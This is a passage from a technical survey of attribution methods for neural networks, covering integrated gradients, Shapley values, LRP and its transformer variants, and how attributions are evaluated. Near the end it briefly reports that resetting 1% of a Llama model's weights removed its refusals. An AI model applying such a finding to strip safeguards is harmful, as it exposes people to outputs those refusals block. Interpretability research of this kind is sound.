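Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. This is not true of another common form of the method, which averages the absolute values of the slopes. The user has to choose the amount of noise, which determines whether SmoothGrad can detect slopes beyond a flat region. In the second example, a noisy copy has a nonzero slope only if the noise pushes x below 1. This happens for 16% of the copies when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and for fewer than one in 2,000 when it is 0.3.

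### Change along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a way around flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the product, the path from zero runs through the points (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. In the second example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

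The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, the computation approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. If the computed scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), there were too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient in most cases but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, whose output was highly nonlinear.

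In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) expanded the output of a smooth model into terms that involve one feature and terms shared by several. They proved that integrated gradients divides each shared term in proportion to the powers of its features, so the split is even only when the powers are equal. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 12, integrated gradients gives 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. Shapley values divide every shared term evenly, so each input gets 6.

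Integrated gradients doesn't remove all the instability of the gradient. In the network from the first section that computes the larger of two inputs, the path from zero to (3, 2.9) never crosses the line where the inputs are equal. The attribution is therefore (3, 0), and it jumps to (0, 3) at (2.9, 3), as it does for gradient times input.

### Differences from a reference activation

DeepLIFT, also from 2017, makes the comparison with a baseline in every layer at once. One forward pass records the activations a′ that the baseline produces, a second records the activations a for the actual input, and a backward pass then distributes the difference between the two outputs:

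R_i←k = ((a_i − a′_i) w_ik / Σ_h (a_h − a′_h) w_hk) · R_k

This is the basic rule of LRP with differences in place of activations. A bias has the same value in both forward passes, so it cancels and absorbs no relevance. In the second example, the rectifier outputs 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input. That change accounts for the whole rise in the output, so the rectifier receives a relevance of 1 and passes it to x.

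The formula above, known as the Rescale rule, covers weighted sums followed by a fixed nonlinear function, but not products of variables. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) rewrote DeepLIFT in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* as a modified gradient that uses the ordinary slope for products, which gives the (6, 6) in the table. They also give the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 3) its output is 3, but DeepLIFT assigns 3 to each input, while integrated gradients assigns 2.25 and 0.75. In their experiments the two methods mostly agreed closely, but DeepLIFT failed on an LSTM, which contains many such products, and they advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on LSTMs. Sarpong and Commey add attention to the components for which the two methods can diverge.

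### Removing features, alone or in groups

Occlusion is the most direct approach. It replaces a feature by its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

O_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i = x′_i)

For the product, removing either input lowers the output by the full 6. The two scores therefore add up to 12, because the method counts the interaction once for each input involved. The scores add up to too little when one input can replace another, as in the network that computes the larger of two inputs. At (3, 2.9), the output is 3, but the scores are only 0.1 and 0.

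Neighbouring pixels are often redundant, so people usually cover whole patches of an image. The patch size affects the result. In one comparison by Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches produced a heatmap that focused on the main subject. Occlusion is also slow. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) counted 3,136 network evaluations for a single photograph, compared with 32 for integrated gradients and 1,000 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for randomly masked versions of the image.

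Shapley values correct the double counting by considering every group of features. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the group, or coalition, S are present. One adds the features one at a time in random order, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all orders:

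φ_i = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain feature i. For the product, x₁ adds nothing if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3. For the maximum of two inputs at (3, 2.9), x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. The average is 1.55, which leaves 1.45 for x₂. These happen to be the scores that LRP's positive-weights rule gave.

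Computing Shapley values exactly requires 2^d values of v, which is generally impractical above about 20 features. Even a single ordering of a 100 × 100 image requires 10,000 calls to the network. SHAP, a family of methods introduced in 2017, made Shapley values practical by approximating them. Its general-purpose version fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for a sample of coalitions. A specialised version for decision trees computes the values exactly and quickly.

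Both occlusion and Shapley values evaluate the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline. If two measurements are always equal in the data, a mixture that changes only one of them is unlike any training example, and the network's output for it may be uninformative. Alternatively, v(S) can be defined as the average output over cases that match the input on the features in S. This stays close to the data but gives different scores from the baseline approach whenever the features depend on each other.

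### Weighted feature maps

Grad-CAM scores positions in a late convolutional layer instead of pixels. Such a layer consists of many channels, each a small map A^k that shows how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. The method averages the gradient of the class score y over all the positions of a channel, uses this average α_k as the channel's weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

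L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij), α_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.25. A position with activations 4 and 2 scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A position with activations 1 and 4 would score −0.5, but taking the maximum with zero changes this to 0, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the class. Computing the heatmap takes one backward pass down to the chosen layer.

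Grad-CAM's result has to be enlarged to the size of the image, which is why its heatmaps look blurred. Averaging the gradient also discards differences in how much a channel matters at different locations. Deng and colleagues show that Grad-CAM treats everything above the chosen layer as a linear function of the channel averages, so it misses interactions, as gradient times input does. It works best as a rough indication of where in an image the evidence lies.

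### Which axioms an explanation has to satisfy

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is right. If a heatmap looks strange, either the model or the method may be at fault, and testing this by removing pixels creates unnatural images. They proposed instead to state requirements, or axioms, and look for a method that meets them. Shapley values have a similar justification. They are the only way to divide a prediction among features that satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the requirement that a feature with no effect gets nothing.

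**Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this most clearly desirable when the model's output is used as a number, such as an insurance premium. Completeness isn't needed to find out whether an applicant would have been approved without one particular debt, which occlusion answers correctly even though its scores don't add up. For the product, the scores (6, 6) correctly predict the effect of removing one input, (3, 3) correctly predict the effect of removing both, and no pair of numbers does both. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they compared, including integrated gradients and occlusion, can correctly predict the effect of removing groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. Completeness makes the prediction correct for the group of all features,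 but it can then be wrong for smaller groups.

**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this in the second example. The requirement follows from completeness, and anyone who claims to measure a contribution relative to a baseline has to accept it, but someone who wants to know what to change next does not. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments, one that grows by a factor of 1.05 in ten years and another that grows by a factor of 10. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final sum and the second only 10,000, but the next dollar should still go into the second because it will grow more there.

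The companion requirement, often called **dummy**, gives a score of zero to any feature that the model ignores. It is hard to justify dropping this requirement when explaining a model, yet some versions of Shapley values violate it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the trained model used only three of them. The version of Shapley values that averages over similar patients also gave credit to the other seven, since they carry information about the three. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. Shapley's uniqueness theorem still holds, but it applies only once v is chosen, and different choices of v lead to different scores.

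**Symmetry** requires equal scores for two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values in both the input and the baseline. Without it, a method could always add x₁ before x₂. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), this would give all the credit to x₂ and still satisfy completeness and dummy. Symmetry seems a reasonable requirement, but more than one method satisfies it. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that does so for every function, and Shapley values, which average over many paths, do too.

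The two methods give different scores for the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because only x₁ limits the output, and Shapley values give (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi later showed which further axioms single out each method. If the function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its Shapley value with a fixed baseline. With integrated gradients it can. If x₁ in the example goes from 2.9 to 3.1, its score drops from 2.9 to 0, although the output rises. However, when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, integrated gradients always gives scores proportional to the inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) it gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley values give 170 and 46.

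The axiom that matters most for LRP is **implementation invariance**, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy it, and DeepLIFT and LRP among those that don't. For example, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂) are the same function when the inputs are never negative, but at (2, 1) LRP's positive-weights rule gives (2, 0) for the first network and (1.33, 0.67) for the second. A version of SHAP that works layer by layer also violates the axiom. For x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs at 1, it gives ½ to the feature that enters the multiplication last and ¼ to each of the other two.

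Sundararajan and colleagues object that training may produce either network by accident, so a user learns nothing of value from the difference. This objection is convincing if the explanation is supposed to describe the function, but less convincing for an engineer who wants to know how this particular network computes its output, because the second network processes x₂ and then cancels it.

### How the baseline can decide the result

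None of the axioms specifies a baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black one because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies this baseline to a photograph of a killer whale. The network recognises the whale with high confidence, but the heatmap does not highlight the black parts of its body.

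This happens because the formula contains the factor x_i − x′_i, which is zero when the pixel and the baseline are both black, whatever the network does with that pixel. With a white baseline, the black skin could get nonzero scores, but the white patches would get zero. Occlusion and baseline Shapley values have the same limitation, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. With white paper as the baseline, all of these methods would give a score of zero to the blank gap at the top of the handwritten 4 from the first section.

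Other baselines have their own problems. A blurred copy of the photograph gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and random noise will sometimes match a pixel by chance. Averaging over many baselines, such as images from the training data, still requires choosing the collection. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score based on inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 depending on the baseline, so a good path can reduce the dependence on the baseline.

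There is still no standard baseline, and recent applied work tends to choose one that is meaningful in its field. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) rejects the zero vector for particle physics because some measurements can't be zero, so the vector wouldn't represent any physical object. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains the classification of microscope slides, compares a slide that contains a tumour with patches from slides that don't. The scores then show how the slide differs from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know than how it differs from an array of zeros. Sundararajan and Najmi also suggest choosing the baseline deliberately. For a rejected loan applicant, it could match the applicant's age and differ only in things the applicant can change, so that only those receive credit.

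### What LRP shares with these methods and where it differs

Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, LRP aims for scores that add up to a known total. For LRP, this total is the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline output, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's epsilon rule, with a negligible ε, gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear function maps zero to zero.

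The two methods differ in the second example because of biases. LRP's basic rule fails there as the gradient does, although Sundararajan and colleagues credited LRP with avoiding that failure. At x = 2 the rectifier outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the final sum, so the bias of 1 receives all the relevance and x gets 0. For the product, the result depends on the rule used for multiplication. An even split gives (3, 3), and the rule that worked best on LSTMs gives (6, 0) if x₁ is the signal and x₂ the gate.

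LRP needs no baseline image and only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds. It can also assign relevance to a black pixel or a blank gap if the first-layer rule allows it. But the user has to choose a rule for every layer and needs access to the network's internals, which Alber notes makes such methods harder to program. Results reported as "LRP" can also come from different rules in every layer, while those reported as "integrated gradients" can differ in the baseline, the path and the number of steps.

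*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) combines integrated gradients with LRP. It applies integrated gradients separately to the attention part and the remaining part of each transformer layer, then links the results as LRP does. Completeness at each boundary plays the role of conservation, so the method doesn't need a rule designed for every operation, but each part needs a baseline. In tests on BERT, a 2018 language model, the baseline for attention had more influence than any other choice on how well the attributions for the separate parts matched an attribution of the whole layer.

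## Relevance in transformers and language models

LIG integrates over whole parts of a layer, which avoids the operations that the original propagation rules don't fit. Most other work on relevance in transformers has looked for a rule for each operation. New rules are needed because the original ones were made for neurons that add up their inputs with fixed weights, and much of a transformer doesn't work that way.

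### Where the original rules fail

Self-attention uses learned weights to turn each token's activations into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares queries with keys, converts the resulting scores Z into attention weights A with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the values:

Z = QKᵀ / √d,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV

Here d is the length of a key. Both factors in the product AV depend on the input, so neither is a fixed weight. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6. If the epsilon rule treats the attention weights as fixed, it assigns relevance of 4 and 2 to the values, and if it treats the values as fixed, it assigns the same amounts to the attention weights. Doing both assigns a total relevance of 12 when only 6 is available.

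The softmax couples all its inputs, since raising one score lowers every other attention weight. Its outputs are also nonzero when all N scores are zero, because each weight is then 1/N. Layer normalisation divides each activation by a measure of the spread of all the activations. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, and the products of gradient and input add up to nearly zero.

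*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, now called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants. This conserves relevance, but none of it reaches the queries and keys, so the result shows what information a token passed on but not why the network attended to it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them.

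### AttnLRP, operation by operation

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that also send relevance through the attention weights.

**Matrix products.** The rule first treats each output O_jp as a sum of products A_ji V_ip and divides the relevance among them in proportion to their size. It then splits each product's share evenly between the two factors:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε)

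The formula for the values is the same except that it sums over j. In the example, the attention weights receive relevance of 2 and 1, and so do the values. The total is 6, so the rule conserves relevance apart from the small amount that ε absorbs. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

**Softmax.** Here the method approximates the function by a straight line at the actual input, which gives

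R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_j R(A_j))

Scores of 1.386 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The relevance of the first score is 1.386 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and that of the second is 0. The first score's relevance is negative because the first token has the smaller value, so attending to it more would lower the output. The two scores receive a total of −0.55 from the 3 units of incoming relevance. The remaining 3.55 stays in a bias term and never reaches a token.

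Achtibat and colleagues accept this gap because softmax outputs 1/N for an input of zero, as if it had a bias. Earlier variants forced conservation, either by spreading the bias's share evenly over the scores or by passing relevance straight through the softmax. Both can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next propagation step then divides by that zero. In an example with LLaMa 2-7b and a question about Mount Everest, the relevance values reached the order of 10¹⁵, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

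The attribution from the softmax rule also depends partly on an offset that has no effect on the model's output. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevance from −0.55 and 0 to −0.95 and 0.40.

**Normalisation.** A straight-line approximation at the actual input would leave over 99% of the relevance in the bias term. AttnLRP instead passes relevance through the division unchanged:

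R(x_i) = R(x_i / g(x))

where g(x) is the divisor. This conserves relevance and amounts to treating the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP does. Achtibat and colleagues show that it also follows from a Taylor expansion around zero. The price is that an activation gets no relevance for shrinking the others by enlarging the divisor.

The remaining operations are simpler. Nonlinear functions of a single number pass on all their relevance, and linear layers use the epsilon rule, or the gamma rule in image transformers. Computing the relevance still takes about one backward pass.

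### How well the new rules did

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, by removing tokens or pixels. They removed the most relevant first, then repeated the test with the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two output curves. For question answering, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer in the text. Higher values in the table are better. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, a competing method, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

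| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

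The large gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP on photographs comes mostly from the gamma rule, not from how they handle attention. When Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP. For image models, they recommend skipping relevance propagation through the softmax if speed matters.

On Mixtral, the attention rules accounted for less than half of the improvement over CP-LRP, raising accuracy from 50% to 70%. New rules for the feed-forward layers, which in this model multiply two computed quantities, raised it to 78%, and rules for the layers that route tokens to different subnetworks raised it to 96%. The question-answering test assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer. A method that suppresses attention to one token at a time did better than AttnLRP on a related measure, the overlap between all positively scored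 tokens and the answer, scoring 0.83 on Mixtral against AttnLRP's 0.72.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with occlusion, usually called leave-one-out in work on text, and identifies two sources of disagreement.

One is the even split of products, which makes each factor's share of a longer product depend on the order of multiplication, as with the layer-by-layer version of SHAP in the previous section. A factor's leave-one-out score doesn't depend on this order. To measure the effect, You and colleagues applied two small attention networks without a softmax to handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. In an ordinary transformer the softmax sits between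 the two products and fixes their order, so this experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in practice.

The other source is the softmax rule. You et al. used BERT on two collections of film reviews, the short excerpts of SST and the longer reviews of IMDB. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. One explanation they offer is that when attention scores are large but similar, the slopes barely distinguish between the tokens, even though removing one could change the output a lot. On IMDB, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

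Leave-one-out is a questionable benchmark. You and colleagues also removed tokens cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On IMDB, AttnLRP scored 6.36, CP-LRP 6.75 and leave-one-out 3.14. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so removing one word may change little even if the model uses that word. The results are a good reason to doubt the softmax rule as a substitute for single removals, but they don't show that CP-LRP describes the model better in general, especially since BERT lacks the multiplicative feed-forward layers that accounted for part of AttnLRP's advantage in the larger models.

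### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so transformers need a separate signal for the position of each token. Some models add a position vector P_i to the token's vector E_i at the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that relevance arriving at this sum belongs partly to the position:

R(P_i) = P_i · R(E_i + P_i) / (E_i + P_i + ε)

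Earlier methods discarded this part. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, Bakish and colleagues found that it made up 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of all relevance.

Many language models, including LLaMA, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the new method assigns half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. Bakish and colleagues justify this with a toy model whose output depends only on position. The usual rules give every token in this model a score of zero, even though the model uses its input.

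The measured gains on language models were small. On LLaMa 2-7b with film reviews, the new method had an activation score of 0.796 (higher is better), compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for positional relevance alone. On DeiT, the new method did better in every test that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half of those that removed the most relevant first.

The gains also depend on how the method combines relevance from different layers. It keeps only the positive contributions, so its final scores no longer satisfy the conservation rule that motivated the method. Without this step, the LLaMa 2 score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The method also adds positional relevance to the score of the token at that position, so a reader of the final heatmap can't tell whether a word mattered for its meaning or its position.

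### Rules for operations instead of models

AttnLRP requires a modified copy of every model it explains. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that software keeps to compute gradients. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and can explain any model built from them without model-specific code.

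The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to each term, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two terms. DynamicLRP postpones the division, leaves a placeholder called a "promise", and continues down the graph until it finds stored activations. It then reconstructs a and b from these activations and divides the relevance.

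DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations across 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a removal test. DynamicLRP was faster but needed 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 0.96 for AttnLRP.

DynamicLRP makes LRP easier to apply but doesn't settle which rules are right. For the image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax, which is the step in dispute. Their suggested rule for addition splits relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values, so a term that lowered the sum gets credit for raising it. Bach and colleagues gave this as an example of a rule that conserves relevance but makes no sense.

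### Why this token and not that one

The contrast that Yin and Neubig drew between candidate tokens also works with LRP, which then starts from the difference between two logits:

Δ = logit(chosen token) − logit(alternative)

Every AttnLRP rule passes on fixed shares of the relevance it receives. Apart from the stabiliser's effect, the result is therefore the same as computing an attribution for each of the two tokens and subtracting one from the other.

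Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of the correct "are", with invented logits of 7.5 for "is" and 6 for "are". For simplicity, assume that no relevance is lost during propagation.

| Input token | Relevance for "is" | Relevance for "are" | Relevance for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| keys | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| to | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
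| cabinet | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

In the attribution for "is" alone, "keys" counts in favour of the error, perhaps because any noun makes a verb more likely. Contrasting "is" with "are" removes this shared effect and shows that "keys" favoured "are" but "cabinet" outweighed it.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this approach to study real errors. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on instruction following, mathematics, programming and AI agent tasks, where the input averaged over 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct path. They also required a logit difference above 1. Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions. The share was highest in mathematics, at 40.7%.

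In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", the 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked a comma above "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its relevance was not negative. When Tan and colleagues gave the same text to the 4-billion-parameter model, the word's relevance was clearly negative. The most common pattern in all four tests was too little weight on relevant tokens.

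This pattern alone shows little more than that the model ignored the instruction. It still helps distinguish this case from one where the instruction had a strong influence but something else outweighed it, which would call for a different remedy. Tan and colleagues also checked the scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens. Masking about two of them, on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error.

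Input scores explained most of the selected failures except in mathematics, where many stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance from layer to layer. For example, one model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. A heatmap can show that the model used the numbers in the formula, but the error was in the calculation.

### From tokens to internal components

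Relevance passes through every neuron on its way to the input, so LRP can also rank the parts of the model. Achtibat and colleagues prompted the language model Phi-1.5 with "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons can influence the output, but the experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the first one contributed to "Arctic".

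The standard way to measure a component's effect is activation patching. It runs the model on a second prompt that calls for a different answer, copies one component's activation from that run into the first, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. A cheaper approximation multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient:

score = (h(first prompt) − h(second prompt)) · ∂Δ/∂h

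Here h is the component's activation and Δ is the logit difference between the two answers. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps this formula but changes how the gradient passes through the transformer's operations, as LRP does, so it can score all components in one backward pass. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no second prompt and only one forward and one backward pass.

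Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, argue that such shortcuts can miss the components that really matter, and learn the ranking instead. Their method gives each component H a score s_H and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

α_H = σ(s_H + c_k)

where σ is a smooth step function and c_k is chosen so that all the α_H add up to a budget k. A component with α = 1 keeps its activation, and one with α = 0 takes the activation from the second prompt. Each training step draws a new k at random and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The result is one ranking in which every smaller selection is contained in the larger ones, like a set of Russian dolls.

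Arora and colleagues compared the learned ranking with AttnLRP, integrated gradients, activation patching and other methods on a public benchmark, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included arithmetic and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The learned ranking did significantly better than every other method they tested. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

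The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked components and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains, with 1 meaning all of it. An average of 5.6 means that the reduced networks favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, so they did not reproduce its behaviour faithfully. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They added a second measure, based on how often the right answer still scores higher with few components, and their method did well on that too.

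The learned method also had an advantage because it was trained on almost the same objective used to test it. It ranks components for a whole task, whereas LRP explains a single prediction and needs no training, so the two methods only partly compete. Arora and colleagues also applied their method to weights, and found that resetting 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training stopped it from refusing requests.

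### Answers that follow long reasoning

Many current language models write out long reasoning before they answer. An attribution explains one token at a time and treats everything before it as input, including text the model wrote itself. Suppose a model miscalculates 17 × 6 as 92 early in its reasoning and ends with "the answer is 92". The relevance for the final number may fall mainly on the earlier "92", which the model copied. That would correctly explain the last step, but the model made the mistake when it first wrote 92.

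LRP does not pass relevance from a generated token back to the computation that produced it, because the model reads that token as a fixed input. One can compute a separate attribution for that token and for the tokens it depended on. However, a chain of reasoning with 2,000 tokens has 2,000 such attributions, and LRP has no rule for combining them into a single explanation of the answer.

Contrasts don't solve this problem, because they require a specific token where the answer went wrong. An error can also build up over several steps that each look acceptable, or a model can make a mistake and later fail to detect it. Tan and colleagues list such accumulated errors as a limitation of their method and suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps. In the instruction-following examples they print, the space for the model's reasoning is empty, so even the successful explanations are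 of answers given without written reasoning.

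## How an attribution can be tested

Most of the comparisons so far tried to measure faithfulness, which concerns what the model does, by removing pixels or tokens and recording how the output changed. Sarpong and Commey contrast this with what a human would do given the same input. A heatmap's plausibility is how well it matches human expectations. Suppose a network detects a lung disease from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful, because the network relied on the watermark.

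*There is More to Attention* (2025) measures faithfulness in image transformers by inserting and deleting pixels in 5,000 photographs. It measures plausibility separately, by comparing heatmaps with records of where people pointed a mouse while viewing a picture, a stand-in for their gaze. A heatmap's overlap with a hand-drawn box around an object also measures plausibility, unless the experimenter knows that the network used the object. The result also depends on how people marked the object. In *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026), Grad-CAM agreed best with single marked points under one group of measures, but best with boxes when only the top 10% of pixels counted.

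Faithfulness has competing definitions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when one removes the highest-scoring features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those features, and should be small. Suppose a model computes 0.8 · max(a, b) + 0.1 · c, all three inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The output is 0.9. One explanation ranks a as the most important input and another ranks c. Removing a changes nothing, because b is still 1, while removing c lowers the output by 0.1, so the second explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only a lowers the output by 0.1, while keeping only c lowers it by 0.8, so the first scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds such reversals among the definitions in the literature.

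### Pixel flipping

The usual removal test for images is called pixel flipping, because Bach and colleagues first ran it by flipping black and white pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their heatmap scores. They then replaced the top patch with random colours, recorded the class score f, and went on to the next patch. The result is the average drop over L replacements:

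AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and AOPC is the area over the perturbation curve. If three replacements lower a score from 10 to 6, then 3, then 2, the AOPC is (0 + 4 + 7 + 8)/4 = 4.75. If another ranking of the same patches gives 9, 7 and 2, the AOPC is 3, because that ranking places the important patches later.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and replaced 100 patches per photograph, or 15.7% of the image. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the image through the network's filters, came second. On one collection, gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order. Several of these researchers had helped invent LRP, but they point out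 that the test doesn't use conservation and so doesn't favour LRP by design.

The main objection is that a photograph covered in patches of coloured noise looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the network no longer recognises the image at all. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the choice of replacement. Some methods have a built-in advantage. For example, occlusion with a black baseline perfectly predicts the effect of blacking out a single patch, because it computes its scores by measuring that effect.

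### Remove and retrain

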